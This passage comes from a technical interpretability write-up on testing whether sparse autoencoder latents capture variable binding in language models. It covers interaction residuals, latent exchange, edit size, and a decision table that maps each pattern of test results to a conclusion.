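Binding can be present even when the residual is small. Suppose two latents mark matching tags and raise the logit difference by 4 only when both are present. The four subsets of these latents give 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a variance of 3. Single-latent effects account for 2 of that 3, so the residual is 1/3, although the effect depends entirely on the match. Adding an unrelated latent that raises the logit difference by 10 contributes another 25 to the variance and reduces the residual to 1/28, or about 4%. For a role-swap test, the researcher should therefore measure the logit difference between the two possible answers and remove only latents that change under the swap, which may not be among the 16 most active.

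A researcher can distinguish missing interactions from a poor dictionary by exchanging all the changed latents together while keeping the error fixed. If this reproduces the swap but the sum of the single effects doesn't, the dictionary captures the binding and the prediction needs interaction terms. The residual should then be large, and pair effects should account for much of it. If the joint exchange fails but exchanging the whole activation succeeds, the dictionary has lost binding that the activation carries. Interaction terms, like PolySAE's products, can't repair this if the latents don't change.

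The size of the edits may cause some of the residual. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell, and the ranking improved in eight of nine settings. Researchers should therefore try smaller edits before attributing the residual to the latents. Reconstruction quality can't replace any of these tests, because it didn't track the residual in a comparison of six matched SAEs.

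### Reading the checks together

The table shows what we can conclude from each pattern of results, assuming the model answers both texts correctly. "Site" means a probe recovers the pairing from the activation on new names. "Exchange" means swapping the candidate latents between texts, and "written edit" means an edit the researcher predicted without running the swapped text.

| Site | Latents follow the swap | Exchange re-pairs the answers | Written edit matches the real swap | Conclusion |
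|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The decomposition captures binding at this site, for the kinds of pairing tested |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for familiar pairings | The decomposition lists pairings, or its dictionary fails on new ones |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The latents carry binding, but their labels, assumed values or summed effects are wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The latents track binding, but the model may not use them here or may have copies elsewhere; exchange the whole layer to decide |
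| Yes | Only as a group | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group | The decomposition captures binding, but no single latent represents it |
| Yes | No | No, but the whole activation does | No | The decomposition has lost the binding, which is probably in the reconstruction error |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes, but the whole activation does not | Yes or no | The edit may use a pathway that is normally dormant; it is not evidence that the model uses this site |
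| No, even with a quadratic probe | No | No | No | The site probably has no binding to capture; try other sites before judging the decomposition |
| No, even with a quadratic probe | Yes | No | No | The latents probably respond to word order or another confound |
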